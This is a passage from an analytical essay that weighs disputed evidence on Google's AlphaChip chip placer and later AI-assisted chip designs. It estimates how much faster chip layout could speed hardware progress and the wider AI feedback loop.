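Some of the results favour AlphaChip. Cheng and colleagues report that it had better total slack than annealing in six of the nine cases, although their results table shows five. On MemPool Group, the largest design, AlphaChip also reached a lower proxy cost than annealing at all three process sizes, but it ran for 90 to 113 hours, while annealing ran for about 11.

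The retest also supports Google's complaint about pre-training. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, the pre-trained model's layout had 31% less wire than the layout from AlphaChip trained from scratch. Pre-training reduced wire in seven of the eight cases in which both versions produced a layout. In the ninth, MemPool Group at 7 nm, training from scratch failed. It also failed on a 532-macro circuit that Cheng and colleagues made by joining four copies of Google's Ariane. The pre-trained model produced layouts in both cases. The 2023 study therefore understated what AlphaChip could do, especially on large blocks. Even with pre-training, however, AlphaChip did not beat annealing on the 532-macro circuit. Annealing's layout had 12% less estimated wire and took 10 hours to produce, compared with 189 for AlphaChip.

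Cheng and colleagues also failed to reproduce a finding behind one of their criticisms. In 2023 they had found that a starting arrangement from commercial software shortened AlphaChip's wires by up to 10%. With the newer code and a 7 nm version of Ariane, AlphaChip did about as well without the starting arrangement.

The timing results vary widely from run to run. Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on the 7 nm Ariane. The proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965, but total negative slack ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Annealing's ranged from 37 to 141 nanoseconds over ten runs. Comparing one run of each method can therefore easily put the wrong one ahead on timing, which weakens the evidence for AlphaChip's lead over annealing and for the timing comparisons in the *Nature* paper. Wire length varied less. Annealing's layouts averaged 11% less wire than AlphaChip's,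 and its worst run used less than AlphaChip's best.

### What the proxy cost misses

In the BlackParrot table, the human expert's layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while annealing has the best proxy cost and the worst total slack. To test how general this mismatch is, Cheng and colleagues ranked 30 AlphaChip layouts of the 7 nm Ariane by proxy cost and by each final metric, then compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of layouts and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

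| Final metric | Correlation with proxy cost |
|---|---|
| Routed wire length | 0.40 |
| Power | 0.32 |
| Total slack | 0.09 |
| Worst slack | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.40 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less wire in about 70% of pairs. On worst slack, that layout was better in about 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Responding to a similar result from 2023, Goldie and colleagues had already said that a weak positive correlation is normal in machine learning, and that the San Diego group had looked only at layouts with a low proxy cost. The second point is reasonable, since leaving out bad layouts makes any correlation look weaker, and the retest again used only layouts with a low proxy cost. The proxy cost may well separate poor layouts from decent ones, but an engineer has to choose among decent layouts, and there it gives almost no guidance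 on timing. More training or computing power would not fix this, because AlphaChip would only get better at minimizing the same score, and annealing has the same problem when it minimizes that score.

### How the public and internal results could both be right

In Google's blind study, engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to those of two commercial placers on most of 20 TPU blocks. But according to Markov, Chatterjee's lawsuit alleges that Google had obtained better results from commercial tools before it submitted the *Nature* paper. Neither side has published the measurements. Even if the blind study is accurate, it is compatible with the San Diego results.

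The most likely reason is the choice of circuits. Google trained its released model on TPU blocks, so the training was more relevant to another TPU block than to BlackParrot, a general-purpose processor. Markov reads the 2022 Google paper as showing that pre-training improves the final layout only when the system has trained on earlier versions of the same design. On that reading, pre-training would help a company that revises its own blocks but not an outsider with an unfamiliar circuit.

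The two groups may also have judged layouts by different criteria. Google's engineers ranked each layout on all its final metrics together, so a layout with longer wires but better timing could win. In the retest, AlphaChip's layouts always used more wire than those from Cadence's placer, but had better total slack in three of the nine cases. Google could also have tuned the proxy-cost weights for each block and kept the best of many runs, whereas the San Diego group used the same weights throughout.

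Improvements in commercial software since 2020 explain less of the difference in results. Goldie and colleagues objected that Cheng and colleagues in San Diego had used a version of Cadence's placer released years after AlphaChip appeared, so Cheng's group ran the 2019 version on the 7 nm Ariane design. Its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's, though its timing was worse. Cadence's placer may not have been in the blind study.

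Outsiders cannot test the explanation based on training data, because Google's 20 training blocks are still private. The San Diego group pre-trained a model on altered copies of its own circuits, but it did worse than Google's. Pre-training failed on MemPool Group whenever the training set contained five or more variants.

The retest's main comparison also leaves out the version of AlphaChip that Google now recommends, in which a newer program called DREAMPlace positions the standard-cell clusters. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because they wanted to test the *Nature* method without mixing in other techniques. They did run it on three circuits at a reviewer's suggestion, but the reviewers later advised leaving the results out of the paper, and the group put them on its project site instead.

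In December 2024 James Larus, the editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit a technical response for peer review. As of 2026 Google had not published a comparison with earlier methods on the usual public circuits.

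## What faster chip layout adds to the hardware feedback loop

If Google's claims are right, AlphaChip needs only hours to produce layouts a few percent better than an engineer's. How much this speeds up hardware progress depends on the share of a chip's schedule spent on floorplanning and on how much a better layout improves the finished chip.

### Time saved

Suppose a chip takes 104 weeks in total, with six spent on floorplanning (the lower figure from the Google talk that Tech Design Forum reported). If all the other work has to wait for the floorplan, floorplanning is on the project's critical path, and removing it would shorten the cycle to 98 weeks. Since 104 / 98 ≈ 1.06, the company would complete chip cycles about 6% faster.

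Faster layout does not bring a chip's finish date forward if other work done at the same time takes longer. AlphaChip also placed only some of the blocks in each TPU. A chip cannot go to the factory until every block is ready, so placing some of them faster may save no time.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If each generation brought the same gain but arrived 6% faster, yearly growth would rise to about 53% (1.49^(104/98) ≈ 1.53).

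| Part of the six weeks on the critical path | Length of cycle | Speed-up | Yearly gain in performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 104 weeks | 0% | 49% |
| Half | 101 weeks | 3% | 51% |
| All | 98 weeks | 6% | 53% |

Even the last row is well within Epoch AI's margin of error. That row is also a high estimate, because part of the yearly gain comes from better manufacturing and memory, which improve on their own schedules.

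Companies also work on several generations at once. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's second chip is deep in development and its third is taking shape, although the first has yet to go into service. If a company starts a new chip on a fixed yearly schedule, saving six weeks on each brings every chip forward by six weeks but doesn't make new chips arrive more often. The benefit is then a one-time gain of about 5% at Epoch AI's rate.

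### Quality gained

Suppose a better layout cuts the energy per operation by 3%. The same power then supports about 3% more computation (1 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03). *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI from before Nvidia's Blackwell chips came out, implies that the industry gains 3% in about a month.

That 3% is close to the average power saving in the *Nature* comparison. Without Block 2, the saving was only 0.9%, or about ten days of progress. These savings are for single blocks. Memory outside the chip, the network and cooling use as much power as before, so a data centre would save a smaller share.

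A better layout also raises efficiency once, without changing how fast it grows. To raise the growth rate, each generation's layouts would have to save a further 3%. With a new generation every two years, that would raise annual growth from 40% to about 42%. Google runs so many chips that even a single 3% saving is worth a lot of money, but a gain of this size is a small part of hardware progress.

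### Testing the three links

These calculations cover the first link of the loop, in which AI improves a chip. AlphaChip is evidence for this link, but if annealing or Cadence's placer would have done as well on the same TPU blocks, the gain from AI was zero rather than 3%, apart from any labour it saved.

The second link is that a better chip improves AI. Google has not published a measurement of how AlphaChip's layouts affected any AI model. Some effect is likely, because developers can use extra computation to train larger models or train them for longer. But Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computation used to train leading language models grows fivefold each year, and at that rate a 3% increase takes about a week.

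The evidence from AlphaChip is weakest for the third link, that better AI improves the next chip. Google reports that AlphaChip's lead over human layouts widened with each TPU generation, but Goldie told Sequoia Capital that this was because AlphaChip had trained on more blocks by then. She did not credit better TPUs. The *Nature* experiments trained AlphaChip on Nvidia graphics processors rather than TPUs. Even on TPUs, a chip 3% faster would have shortened the 48 hours of pre-training by less than an hour and a half.

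More computing power would probably not have helped much anyway, because of the limits of the proxy cost. The published work therefore does not show that AlphaChip closes the feedback loop.

### What people have concluded from the case

Goldie and Mirhoseini draw the most ambitious conclusion, telling Sequoia Capital that slow chip design, a problem they raised in their 2020 preprint, is the bottleneck holding back AI. Goldie added that the industry trains its models on graphics processors, which originally had a different purpose, and that hardware designed together with the models would get more out of the same computing budget. Their company, Ricursive Intelligence, wants to let customers go "designless", meaning they could order custom chips without employing hundreds or thousands of designers.

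This argument is about the whole of chip design, and AlphaChip automated one stage. Mirhoseini made the same distinction in the interview, saying that AlphaChip was aimed at one part of physical design, while Ricursive aims to cover the whole process. Cutting design time from two years to a few months would mean designers didn't have to predict what AI models will need nearly as far ahead, but saving six weeks would make little difference. So the case for Ricursive depends mainly on what newer systems can do at the other stages, and only slightly on AlphaChip's record.

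Ricursive Intelligence has not yet reported a chip, but it has released a language model, which it describes in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The company says that a private variant of the model powers its chip-design platform, and that it built the model to "begin closing the loop" between models and hardware. For now, Ricursive has adapted its model to hardware rather than the reverse, by designing it to train and run efficiently on Nvidia's existing chips.

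People who write about AI takeoff, the possibility that AI progress speeds up sharply once AI does the research, have expected less from chip layout. In a 2021 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a major topic, the guess was a gain of about 10%. If that means chips 10% better than they would otherwise have been, it equals about three months of progress in performance per dollar. This is more than the 3% above but still a modest gain.

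Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, published in 2025, is more useful here because it separates three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the programs and training methods behind AI.
- In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the quality of chips.
- In the chip-production loop, AI helps to make more chips.

Forethought, a research organisation, expects AI to automate the software loop first, because the only long delay in that loop is training new models. It expects chip production to come last because companies have to build new factories. An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not need better chips. What Forethought calls an "AI-technology" explosion would need improvements in both software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion would also need more chip production.

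AlphaChip covers a small part of the chip-technology loop. That loop also includes better manufacturing equipment, such as ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Some of those improvements require new factories.

Hardware progress also depends on chip production. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. Combined with the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, this implies that spending on chips grows by about two-thirds a year, so more than half of the growth in computing power comes from buying more chips. Making those chips requires factory capacity and memory, which better placement does not provide. Smaller circuits would let a factory fit more chips on each silicon wafer, but Google treats the area of a block as fixed when it runs AlphaChip.

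### Chip design with general AI models

The newer evidence comes mostly from general-purpose language models, which work mainly on the circuit code that engineers write long before anyone places a macro. The third link is more plausible for these models than it was for AlphaChip, because better chips help companies train better general models, which can then work on the next chip.

OpenAI published the largest set of results in November 2026. The details here come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026). The table also lists a circuit change by Google's AlphaEvolve and a design from the start-up Architect Labs.

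| Design | Reported result | Baseline | Does the silicon exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Jalapeño, vector unit | About 13% less logic area | The unit without the AI's changes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño, matrix unit | About 10% less logic area | The unit without the AI's changes | Yes |
| AMD's flagship graphics processor | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | A design AMD had already optimized | AMD has taped out some of the changes |
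| Two open RISC-V processor cores | Newer models scored higher, in one case about double | Earlier OpenAI models | No, only simulations and tool estimates |
| AlphaEvolve's TPU circuit | Unneeded bits removed, no percentage given | Google's existing circuit | Planned for a later TPU as of 2025 |
| Architect Labs' Redwood | 3.4 times the performance per watt | Measurements of an Nvidia Jetson | No, the design runs on a reprogrammable chip |

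**Jalapeño**, OpenAI's first chip of its own, is for inference, which means running trained models. In the vector unit, which does many calculations in parallel, OpenAI's models looked for other ways to arrange the logic and divide each calculation into steps, which let circuits share parts and store fewer intermediate results. In the matrix unit, the models redesigned a multiplier to take up about 15% less area and finish in one clock cycle instead of two. The design team estimated the area savings, and tests on the first chips confirmed that the new circuits work. The savings apply only to the logic in these two units, so the whole chip probably shrank by a smaller percentage.

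OpenAI also reports that, on three public AI models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as the Nvidia systems it was tested against. This is a much bigger gain than 13%, but most of it can't be credited to AI. The chip's engineers designed its architecture, memory and network together for language models, and nobody built a version without AI's help to compare it with. The result does support one part of Ricursive's argument, that chips made for a particular kind of work can beat more general ones by a wide margin.

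The time savings are also hard to pin down. OpenAI counts nine months from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. According to Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI halved the usual development time. If that is right and AI deserves all the credit, the nine months saved would be worth about 35% in performance per dollar, compared with 5% for the six weeks of floorplanning. AI probably doesn't deserve all the credit, since SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that tested Jalapeño in OpenAI's lab, accepts that AI sped up the design but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team.

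On the second link, Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the chip isn't designed for training new models, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for that. Faster inference could still help, because AI agents that write and test circuit code run on inference chips. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, too late for the chip to have helped with its own design.

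The AMD result may be the most impressive, because experienced engineers had already optimized the baseline product. OpenAI's models rewrote the circuit code, and Synopsys tools checked that each rewritten part still behaved the same and estimated its power, speed and area. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI describes this as about a year's worth of progress in under five months. AMD also saw single-digit percentage gains on major parts of its next flagship CPU. These figures came from OpenAI, and "up to 14%" is the best case, not the average. The newspaper could not find an announcement from AMD, and the products have no public names or shipping dates.

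OpenAI's tests on **RISC-V cores**, small processors with publicly available designs, bear most directly on the third link. The models had to rewrite a core so that it executed more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it failed the correctness checks or grew to more than 16 times the original area. With about 112,000 tokens of text to work with per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best average on both cores, and on one of them it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. Google never showed that better hardware made AlphaChip better at chip design. OpenAI's results show that newer models are better at a chip-design task, but they don't show that better chips caused the improvement, since changes in training methods could explain it.

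In a second test, all five models did better when they designed a core from written requirements than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI cautions that part of this gain may come from leaving out features of the original cores that the test did not need. It adds that a more realistic test would use tighter area limits and check timing after layout. The timing check matters because the proxy cost predicted timing poorly for AlphaChip.

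**AlphaEvolve** is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become the starting point for more changes. In its 2025 white paper, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. TPU engineers checked the change and put it into an upcoming chip. But synthesis software used later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip may have gained little or nothing. AlphaEvolve also sped up code used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This software result looks more important for feedback. Gemini powers AlphaEvolve, so the speedup closes a small loop in software, and Google benefited without waiting for a new chip.

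The claims for **Redwood** are the boldest and the least supported. Architect Labs says that its AI system designed and verified this AI chip in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. The design runs on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. The company projected how the design would perform if Samsung made it on an 8 nm process, and compared that projection with measurements of an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots. Architect Labs says it based the projection on measurements from the gate array, but it can still miss losses that appear only after layout and manufacture. The company also calls the result a recursive self-improvement loop. So far this is a company's claim about an unmanufactured chip, and the chip is meant for robots and other small devices, not for the data centres where companies train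 large models.

### How far AlphaChip's record bears on newer systems

Thomas Andersen, who heads AI and machine learning at Synopsys, was sceptical of methods like AlphaChip in *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, an industry panel that Semiconductor Engineering published in April 2026. He said that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of design software had not "really panned out". He does not expect AI to replace those algorithms, but he expects it to automate much of the work of the engineers who run the tools, such as debugging and repeated refinement, within about two years.

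Andersen works for a competitor and did not mention AlphaChip by name. His colleague Anand Thiruvengadam, in Semiconductor Engineering's *The Limits Of AI's Role In EDA Tools*, traced the company's recent AI products to reinforcement-learning optimization. Both could be right if reinforcement learning is better at guiding existing tools than at replacing the algorithms inside them. Synopsys has since invested in the approach Andersen favours, announcing a multi-year partnership with OpenAI in September 2026 on GPT-Synopsys, a model that will operate its design tools (Synopsys, 2026).

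Andersen's distinction also explains why resolving the AlphaChip dispute would not settle the newer cases. AlphaChip competes with placement algorithms that researchers have improved for decades, while language models that rewrite circuit code do work that human engineers used to do and use the established tools to check it. Jalapeño's multiplier finishes in one clock cycle instead of two whether or not AlphaChip beats annealing, and confirming Google's claims about AlphaChip would not make the AMD figures any more reliable.

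Most of the newer results have the same weakness as Google's, because they come from companies that measured their own private designs. The RISC-V cores are an exception because their designs are public, so outside researchers can give the same task to other models or to human engineers and compare the results.
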